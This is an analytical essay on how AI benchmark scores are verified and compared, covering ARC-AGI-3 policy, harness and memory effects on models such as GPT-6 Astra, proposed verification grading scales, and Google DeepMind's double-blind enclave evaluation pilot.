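Each published score comes from a single run, presumably to save money, and the policy gives no margin of error. If each of the 55 games were a coin toss between full marks and zero, scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The real figure is probably smaller, because a model will consistently master some games and fail others, but one run is not enough to calculate it.

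The policy also caps the cost of each semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize has not kept to this. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) admitted that the Claude Opus 4.8 run had exceeded the cap and promised a maximum cost per game. Three months later, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in 12 configurations, with runs costing between $17,332 and $49,791 and about $358,500 in total. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists these costs but doesn't explain the exception, and the notes to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still said that the leaderboard shows only systems costing less than $10,000.

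If ARC Prize had enforced the cap, none of Astra's 12 runs would have finished. Unfinished tasks count as wrong, so a model exempt from the cap could unfairly beat an equally good model that was held to it. However, there is no sign that ARC Prize has cut off any of Astra's rivals at the cap.

### What the gap between public and hidden scores can reveal

Outside teams can submit their own systems for verification. ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the system's results on the public and semi-private tasks are close enough, and the permitted gap depends on the version of the benchmark.

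| Version | Permitted gap | Which tasks are harder, according to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | semi-private |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | about equal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | public |

A system that scores 60% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and 30% on the semi-private ones has probably learned the public tasks themselves. ARC Prize also tracks the gap between the two scores over time. If it narrows, the semi-private tasks may have started to leak.

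The policy says ARC-AGI-3's public games are harder than the semi-private ones, but the April paper says ARC Prize deliberately made them easier, so it is unclear which set should produce higher scores. The published scores of two models are consistent with the paper. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.4% on the semi-private ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. A public score 10 points above the semi-private one is normal if the public games are easier, but suspicious if they are harder.

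A fixed number of points is also a crude test. A system that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the hidden ones would pass the 15-point limit. The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 has the opposite problem. If its two sets of 120 tasks were random draws from the same pool, a system that could solve half the pool would exceed the limit by chance about 65% of the time. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets, which should make chance gaps smaller, but only a very close match would keep them within 3 points.

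The gap can't reveal training on similar tasks, because such training raises both scores. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this for the older versions by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. Chollet and colleagues believe that leading models have had this kind of exposure, accidentally or deliberately. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. They couldn't measure how much this familiarity had helped. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore made the hidden games different in kind from the public ones.

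### Two models called o3

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% and 87.5% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the lower score came from 6 samples per task and the higher one from 1,024, which took about 170 times as much compute. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per task. Only the lower score met the $10,000 limit and went on the public leaderboard.

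The system could submit only two answers per grid, so it had to choose among its samples without an answer key. The 87.5% is therefore not a pass@1,024 score. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system chose. With the extra samples, it solved about 12 more tasks, at roughly $38,000 per additional task.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of 400 tasks. The rules allowed this, since the training set exists to teach the format. But ARC Prize had no version of the model without this training for comparison, so it is unknown how much those 300 tasks contributed to the scores. On a separate set of 400 public tasks, the preview scored 82.8% and 91.5%, 7 and 4 points above its semi-private scores. Both gaps are within the current 10-point limit, which is some evidence against memorisation of individual tasks, but they don't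 show how much the model gained from knowing the format.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private set at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. The released model had less computing power available per task, could process images, and had extra training for use in products. OpenAI also hadn't trained it directly on ARC-AGI tasks. Any of these differences could have contributed to the drop from the preview's 76% to 53%, and their effects can't be separated using the scores alone.

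Missing answers made the comparison harder still. At medium effort, o3 returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort, o3 answered 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. That figure lies between the preview's two scores, so readers could easily have taken it as confirming them. ARC Prize left it off the leaderboard because o3 tended to return answers to the easier tasks first. With the missing answers marked wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

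### GPT-5.6 Sol and two memory settings

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it ruled out harnesses for official scores, having seen how much they could raise results. On ARC-AGI-2, a harness by the company Poetiq had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a score with a custom harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

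Some software still has to pass the game to the model and return its moves. ARC Prize used a minimal version that gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried the model's visible reply forward to the next turn.

Even this simple design suited some models better than others. In June, ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models replied with only their next move, while other models wrote out their thinking and could read it again on the next turn. ARC Prize changed the prompt to say that the reply would be carried forward. It didn't retest the six models already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after June come from different prompts.

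OpenAI found a larger effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and OpenAI wanted to know why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly on simple puzzles. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the model's memory.

Sol reasons privately before it replies. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost its early observations too.

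OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting alone, so we can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

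Under ARC Prize's grades, the 38.3% counts as a community result at best, because OpenAI ran the test itself on public tasks. OpenAI's main comparison is still sound in this respect, since both scores come from the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes an unsound comparison between the 38.3% and the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games. Under the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was about 59% of its public one. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games, still behind Opus 5. This is a rough guess, but it shows that the headline's claim doesn't follow from the two scores.

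### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on the same semi-private games in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
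|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level and about 3.7 times faster overall. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels.

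Oddly, Astra's Standard score was 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't comment on this. Each score comes from one run, so chance is a possible explanation, but a weak one. Even if every game were all-or-nothing and its result purely random, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 8 points, and the actual difference is nearly 18.

A more likely explanation is that with reasoning turned off, Astra did its thinking in the visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it would have done some of that thinking in hidden reasoning, which the harness deleted. The "none" run was also the most expensive of the 12, as would be expected if the model had to reprocess long replies on every turn. Reading the replies from both runs would show whether this explanation is right.

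Astra's 99.9% soon appeared beside Sol's 7.8%, as if both came from the same test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The two models' adapter scores aren't comparable, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games. TNW also reports that OpenAI's draft for the press gave Astra's score as 98.6%, the figure for maximum effort, but the published announcement gave 99.99%.

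ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats every model alike. The model receives all the information it needs and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to succeed under those conditions. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex preserve that reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures the model in a state those products' users never encounter.

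Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point, according to The Decoder. He still rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, but thinks general settings are fair if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are public. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

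Both harnesses are legitimate, but OpenAI has the stronger argument when the comparison is with people. ARC Prize discounts a third set of Astra results, from a harness that let the model write and run code, because the human testers had no such tools. But the human testers could remember their thinking from the previous move, and in the Standard harness Astra could not unless it had written it down. The advantage of the Standard harness is that outsiders can read everything the model carries forward, which is how ARC Prize discovered that Astra had invented a compact algebraic notation for tracking the games. With the adapter, the retained reasoning stays hidden on OpenAI's servers.

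### Claude Opus 5 and training on the format

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games in July 2026. The previous record was Sol's 7.8%, and Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored about 1.5%. *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that ARC Prize had time to test the model only at high effort. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning.

Guanghan Ning maintains Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

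Ning thought this pattern fitted a model that had trained on games of the same type. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so such training was possible. Testing on the semi-private games can't rule it out, because keeping those games secret protects against what *ARC-AGI-3* calls task-specific overfitting, where a system learns particular games, but much less against domain-specific overfitting, where it practises on many similar games.

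Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less. Ning expects developers to train for the best-known interactive benchmark first and for a wider range of puzzles later, as happened with coding tests.

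The scoring rule may also explain part of the difference. Because ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency, a model's score rises from 1% to 25% when it goes from using ten times as many actions as a human to twice as many. A benchmark that only counted finished levels might show no change. To separate better reasoning from practice on the format, someone would have to score both models by the same rule on several unfamiliar kinds of game. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, but publishing what it trained on could also help.

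### Verified results since September 2026

After GPT-6, five more models scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3 within three months. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 94.2% | 96.37% |
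| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The best models now score too closely for ARC-AGI-3 to rank them. One game is worth 1.8 points, so GPT-6.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is half a game in a single run.

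The larger differences are also hard to interpret. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Sonnet may be far better at exploring unfamiliar games, or may have had more practice at them. The two models may also have been run with different harnesses, which the list doesn't name. The choice of harness changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by at least 36 points at every effort level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's 100% came from a provider adapter.

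Some models have no ARC-AGI-3 score on the list, including Claude Fable 5, released in June, which scored 98.5% and 89.2% on the older versions. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3, but the list includes neither that figure nor a reason for the missing score. A provider that won't agree to delete the tasks can't take part, so a dispute over data retention could delay a test. Such a dispute is very unlikely to have blocked Fable 5 permanently, since ARC Prize requires the same agreement for the older versions, on which the model has scores.

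On 4 December, ARC Prize announced the winners of its 2026 competition, which uses the fully private tasks, the strictest grade of verification. Faisal reports that the best entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that the Tufa Labs team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The winning systems are open source and can run offline, so no outside company needs to see the tasks. However, competitors may build their systems specifically for ARC-AGI, which ARC Prize doesn't allow for official scores of commercial models. The tasks behind the 72.56% were therefore kept more secret than those behind GPT-6.2's 100%, but the score is weaker evidence that the system can handle games it wasn't built for.

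## Whether verification grades make claims comparable

ARC Prize's grades record two conditions of a test: who ran it and how secret the tasks were. Other researchers have proposed ordered scales for other parts of AI testing. None of these grades captures everything that matters about a test, so two scores with the same grade may not be comparable. Readers usually need to know the separate conditions behind each score to compare them fairly.

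### Four proposed scales

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) places one released version of an AI agent on one of eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes. Language model judges rate 40 features, such as a limit on how long a run can last, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level. The assessment also records how strong the evidence is for each rating. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are documentation, the agent's code, runs that the developer submits, a published test suite that anyone can rerun, the assessor's own tests, and a test by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor.

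An agent can't earn more than two stripes until someone has shown its main safety features working in actual runs, and the seventh stripe requires independent testing. Each test scenario must be run at least five times and succeed every time, in effect a pass^5 standard. The stripes measure how carefully the developer built the agent and how well the evidence supports this, not how good the agent is at its job.

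*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) proposes the PROOF Ladder, which has six levels for scientific results that AI coding agents helped produce.

| Level | What the researchers must have done |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | kept the code and data consistent, tested and under version control |
| 2. Published | released the data and declared how they used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | published instructions for regenerating the results, ideally byte for byte |
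| 4. Traceable | published the full history, including raw data and every prompt |
| 5. Regenerated | repeated the analysis with a different AI agent and got results within limits stated in advance |
| 6. Attested | had independent researchers publicly confirm that they regenerated the results too |

Barnes points out that even a level 6 result can be wrong, because the observations may be corrupt or several AI agents may make the same mistake.

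*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) deals with experiments on people. For example, researchers give a random half of the participants access to an AI system and compare the two halves' performance. At level 1, the researchers disclose their methods, and at level 2, they share their data and code. At level 3, an independent party confirms that the disclosures are complete and that the code produces the reported results. At level 4, others try to repeat the work.

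*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) assigns checkers a level from 0 to 5 according to where they get the standard they apply. At level 0, the only check is a language model's judgment that the answer is correct. A level 1 checker applies fixed rules taken from the problem itself, such as a required format. A level 2 checker uses something independent of the model, such as an answer key or the result of running a program. Level 3 uses a formal system that can also prove that nothing is missing for a single property, and level 4 does the same for a whole domain. Level 5 would do this for every property, which is impossible.

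Moving from level 2 to level 3 means checking that an answer is complete as well as correct. Putting x = 2 into the equation x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal the missing solution, −2. Yin also reviewed 17 papers on checking the output of language models and found that they used "level" in at least five senses, including how finely a checker divides an answer and what should happen after it finds an error. A high level in one sense doesn't imply a high level in another.

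### What a single grade merges

The fourth level for randomised trials combines three kinds of repetition. Others can rerun the same analysis on the same data, try a different but reasonable analysis, or run the experiment again with new participants. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that success in one is almost uncorrelated with success in the others. When researchers in the social and behavioural sciences reanalysed published data, 74% of the reanalyses reached the same general conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original figure. Two studies can therefore both reach level 4 after passing different checks. The first three levels don't have this problem, because each includes the one below it.

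AgentStripes calculates a feature's credit by multiplying its rating, as a share of the maximum, by a factor for the strength of the evidence. A top-rated safeguard that appears only in one agent's documentation earns 1 × 0.5, or 0.50. An adequate safeguard that assessors found in another agent's code earns 2/3 × 0.7, or 0.47. The credits are almost equal, although the first agent may not have a working safeguard.

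Naik and colleagues recognise the problem and state that "a bare stripe count is not a result". They require the assessor to publish the count with the range of possible levels, the strength of the evidence, the date, the versions of the method and judges, and whether the assessor was independent. When they tried the scale on 30 public agents, the judges gave 27 the same level when they reread the same files. Only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same when the judges saw a different selection of files. A difference of one stripe between two agents could therefore come from the choice of files.

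Claims with the same grade can also differ within a condition that the grade covers. Under Yin's scale, a small set of unit tests and a thorough one are both level 2, because both run the program. A stricter checker can change a score a great deal. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects decided whether they would accept each of 296 AI-written repairs. Their acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the score from the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written repairs that the projects had adopted, so METR counted a 34% acceptance rate for a model as 50%.

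Conditions that a grade doesn't cover can matter just as much. ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores about 36 points apart on the same hidden games at the same effort level, and both had the same grade.

These problems are hard to avoid, because a single scale has to put every test in one order. If each of the six verification conditions could only be strict or loose, there would be 64 kinds of test and 2,016 pairs. In 665 of those pairs, about a third, one test is at least as strict as the other on every condition. In the rest, each test is stricter on at least one condition, so the scale's designers have to decide, for example, how many extra attempts are as serious as one leaked task. No single answer would suit every model. When Cursor closed off access to published answers on one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 9.1 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 0.3.

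### Comparing claims condition by condition

The alternative is to list the conditions separately and rank two claims only when one test was at least as strict as the other in every respect. In an invented example, four models take tests that differ only in the number of attempts and in whether the tasks are public.

| Model | Score | Attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocet | 80% | one (pass@1) | public |
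| Bittern | 70% | one (pass@1) | held-out |
| Curlew | 85% | eight (pass@8) | held-out |
| Dunlin | 65% | one (pass@1) | public |

Bittern scored 70% on held-out tasks, a stricter test than the public tasks on which Dunlin scored 65%. If loosening a condition never lowers a score, Bittern would get at least 70% on the public tasks, and Dunlin would get at most 65% on the held-out ones. Bittern would therefore lead under either set of conditions, even though the two models never took the same test.

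The same reasoning settles only one of the other five pairs.

| Pair | Stricter test | Higher score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocet and Dunlin | equally strict | Avocet | Avocet leads |
| Bittern and Dunlin | Bittern's | Bittern | Bittern leads |
| Avocet and Bittern | Bittern's | Avocet | no ranking |
| Bittern and Curlew | Bittern's | Curlew | no ranking |
| Avocet and Curlew | neither | Curlew | no ranking |
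| Curlew and Dunlin | neither | Curlew | no ranking |

Avocet is 10 points ahead of Bittern, but it may have been trained on the public tasks. Avocet is the better model if it would score 75% on held-out tasks, but not if it would score 60%. Curlew's lead over Bittern could come entirely from its seven extra attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a pass@8 of 85% could have a pass@1 anywhere from about 21% to 85%. The rule doesn't apply to Curlew and Avocet or to Curlew and Dunlin, whichever score is higher, because Curlew's test was stricter than the other two in one respect and looser in another.

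If the grade recorded only the secrecy of the tasks, Curlew and Bittern would share the top grade, and Curlew would look like the best model because it has the highest score of all four. But a user who gave Curlew one try at each task might find that it failed almost four out of five.

Curlew's developer could settle two more pairs without running any new tests. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and the developer publishes the number of successes on each. If these total 544 in 800 attempts, Curlew's pass@1 is 68%. That is below Bittern's 70% under the same conditions, and above Dunlin's 65% under stricter ones. Avocet still couldn't be ranked against Bittern or Curlew until someone tested it on held-out tasks.

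These rankings also need a margin of error. On a 100-task benchmark, the standard error of the difference between Bittern's and Dunlin's scores is nearly 7 points, so chance could easily explain a 5-point lead. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the same lead would be fairly convincing.

### When looser conditions lower scores

The rule holds only if looser conditions never lower a score. This is always true for pass@k, because an extra attempt can't undo an earlier success. Loosening other conditions usually doesn't lower a score either, but it can. A majority vote gives a model more attempts but lowers its score on tasks where its most common answer is wrong. More reasoning normally helps, but in one of ARC Prize's harnesses, Astra scored lower with low reasoning effort than with none.

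Comparing public with held-out tasks also requires the two sets to be equally difficult. If Bittern's held-out tasks were easier than Dunlin's public ones, Bittern's lead would not show that it is more capable. Benchmark makers can largely avoid this problem by writing all the tasks first and then choosing at random which ones to publish.

The harness is the hardest condition to compare, because there is often no strict or loose version of it. A harness that gives a model better tools may also give it less room to reason. One solution is to rank only claims verified with the same harness. Another is to treat each model and its harness as a single system, and rank the systems rather than the models. The second approach suits someone who is choosing between two finished products, but not someone who plans to build a product around one of the models.

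### Settings that grades usually omit

A grade can't safely ignore differences in harness and settings, because they can change scores substantially. In Epoch AI's coding tests, changing the scaffold alone moved some scores by more than 10 points. Testing programs also vary in smaller settings, such as temperature. Of four common programs that Epoch AI compared, one sets the temperature to 0 by default, two to 0.5 and one to 1.

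Which company hosted the model mattered more. Anyone can run an open model, so many companies offer access to the same one. Epoch AI gave several open models the 198 science questions through different hosts and kept everything else the same. It averaged four runs for each, and when a host returned an error, it retried up to three times before counting the answer as wrong.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI chart in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored around 80% through two hosts and below 40% through two others. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests that came too quickly. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the host, so three supposedly different settings performed alike. These problems affected new models more than established ones, which is a problem because most people look at a model's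 scores when it is new.

To measure how much the hosts differed, Epoch AI counted errors as failures. It normally makes sure no errors remain in the scores on its own benchmarking page, so a careful tester would see a much smaller gap between hosts. But readers can't tell from a grade such as "tested by a third party" how careful the third party was.

The API a tester uses to access a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI relays a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own API than through a widely used standard one. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from a similar change. Developers have an interest in recommending their own APIs, but others can easily check the difference.

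Faults in the test machines can also lower a score. Anthropic found that its results on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

A harness can also change how many tokens a model uses more than it changes the model's score. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, or four tasks, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two claims with the same grade and almost the same score could therefore describe systems with very different running costs.

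Even a single tester's scores can stop being comparable over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved the scaffold, test machines and token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. A grade based on the tester and the benchmark would not have changed, because both stayed the same. Epoch AI gave the new setup a new version number, retested important models, and removed the older results from its default chart.

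Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also lists its conditions well. It gives the tools, token limits and number of tasks, and explains that the model has no internet access and can't see later changes to the code. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller because models had solved at least 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

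Small effects can compound when several settings are unfavourable. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calculates that if each of nine settings preserves 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve 63%. If each preserves 90%, only 39% remains. The calculation treats the settings as independent, although the paper accepts that in practice one can make up for another. The result still suggests that a list of conditions should include settings that seem unimportant on their own.

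### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Task secrecy is one condition that testers can now control more tightly. To test a commercial model, an outsider normally sends the tasks to the developer's servers, and the developer promises not to keep them. The outsider could instead ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but developers guard these closely. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which an outsider could test a model without revealing the tasks to the developer or receiving the weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

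*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for a test of Google's Gemini model in which the outside evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses. The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read the contents.

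1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special access.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and both parties check that it matches the software they agreed to.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any code for analysing the responses.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out. The enclave limits the hidden parts to approved operations that can't send data outside.
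5. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

The evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests that the industry group MLCommons maintains. The prompts, from a reserve that no model had processed, covered areas such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff judged the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical report gives no scores.

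OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* compares the 2026 pilot with a 2024 trial of the same software. In the trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used an old public model and public questions, so neither had anything to lose if the protection failed. In the pilot, both sides risked exposing real secrets.

The protection in the pilot was still weaker than the design allows. An enclave keeps its contents secret unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it. This is most reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the result, but here Google owned both the model and the cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the software fingerprint, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge required evaluators to trust Google more. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect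 all the code that runs Gemini, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work.

A fully working version would still control only one of the six conditions, prior exposure to the tasks. It could stop ARC Prize's semi-private games from leaking through developers' servers, but it wouldn't determine how many attempts the model gets or whether the harness suits it. It also wouldn't stop a developer from testing many versions and announcing the best. Trask and colleagues mention one leading AI company that tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. In a double-blind test, the evaluator would at least know how many versions it had tested and could publish the number.

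### The case for grades and their costs

Someone choosing among a dozen models won't study six conditions for each. A grade lets them quickly set aside the weakest evidence, such as developers' self-reported scores on public tasks. ARC Prize's distinction between community and semi-private results is useful for this, even though it can't rank results within a grade.

Grades may also encourage developers to disclose more. AgentStripes shows developers how to reach the next level, for example by setting a step limit and a time limit for every run. Barnes suggests that AI companies announcing scientific results should state the highest level they have reached on the PROOF Ladder. If this became customary, readers would notice when a company left its level out.

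Some evidence suggests that disclosure rules work. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research showing that journals requiring authors to share their data publish more reproducible results. But those journals required the data itself, so the evidence supports mandatory disclosure more than it supports grading.

High grades can be expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost up to about $50,000 each. Encryption slows the computing in a double-blind test by less than 5%, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took a great deal of people's time. Barnes expects researchers to seek the top level of the PROOF Ladder only for major claims, such as the discovery of life on another planet. A small developer with a good model may therefore have a low grade because it couldn't afford a higher one, and readers could mistake the low grade for evidence of a worse model.

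High grades can also give false assurance. Naik and colleagues haven't yet shown that stripe levels predict anything, so they say nobody should use them to certify an agent, rank agents publicly or decide whether to deploy one. A customer who sees seven stripes on a product page is unlikely to know this. A stripe level also applies only to the version that the assessor examined, and Naik and colleagues want a new assessment after twelve months even if that version hasn't changed.

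Having one organisation test all the models in one scaffold, as CAIS does, avoids much of the problem, although it puts some models at a disadvantage. Epoch AI therefore recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out how much AI can do at its best.

On balance, grades seem worth having if each covers a single condition and appears beside the grades for the other conditions. "Held-out tasks, one attempt, independent tester" is only a few words longer than "grade 3" and lets readers apply the ranking rule themselves.

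### What a report has to publish

To recompute a score, readers need the number of attempts and successes for each task. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of four tasks and succeeds 5, 3, 1 and 0 times. Its pass@1 is 45%, its pass@5 is 75% and its pass^5 is 25%. If the fourth task turns out to be broken, readers can drop it and get 60%, 100% and 33%. They couldn't do any of these calculations from an announcement that gave only the 75%.

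A reader needs the answers themselves, not just success counts, to recompute a majority vote. Repeating the test also requires the exact model version, date, prompts, harness, settings, tools and checker. The report should identify any tasks the tester left out and any attempts that failed because of a technical error.

Publishing all this needn't take much space. Stanford HELM (2025), a university project that evaluates language models, offers downloadable files of the prompts, responses and statistics for every question in a test of one of Google's Gemini models on a safety benchmark. The file that specifies the run is only 1.9 kilobytes.

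Testers who want to keep a benchmark's prompts secret can still number the tasks and publish the counts for each one. If they use the same numbers for every model, readers can also see whether two models fail on the same tasks. Tests of dangerous abilities need more care. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests related to chemical and biological weapons, asks developers to state which results would show that a model has a worrying ability and which would rule it out. It also warns that some details of such tests could help people misuse AI.

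Developers' reports usually give some of the conditions. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) names the exact model and states that scores come from single attempts unless otherwise noted, with no majority voting. It adds that the tests used default sampling settings and a high level of reasoning, and that Google averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. A reader can tell that these are pass@1 scores and not the result of a 64-sample vote, but would also need the number of trials and the results for each task to calculate a margin of error.

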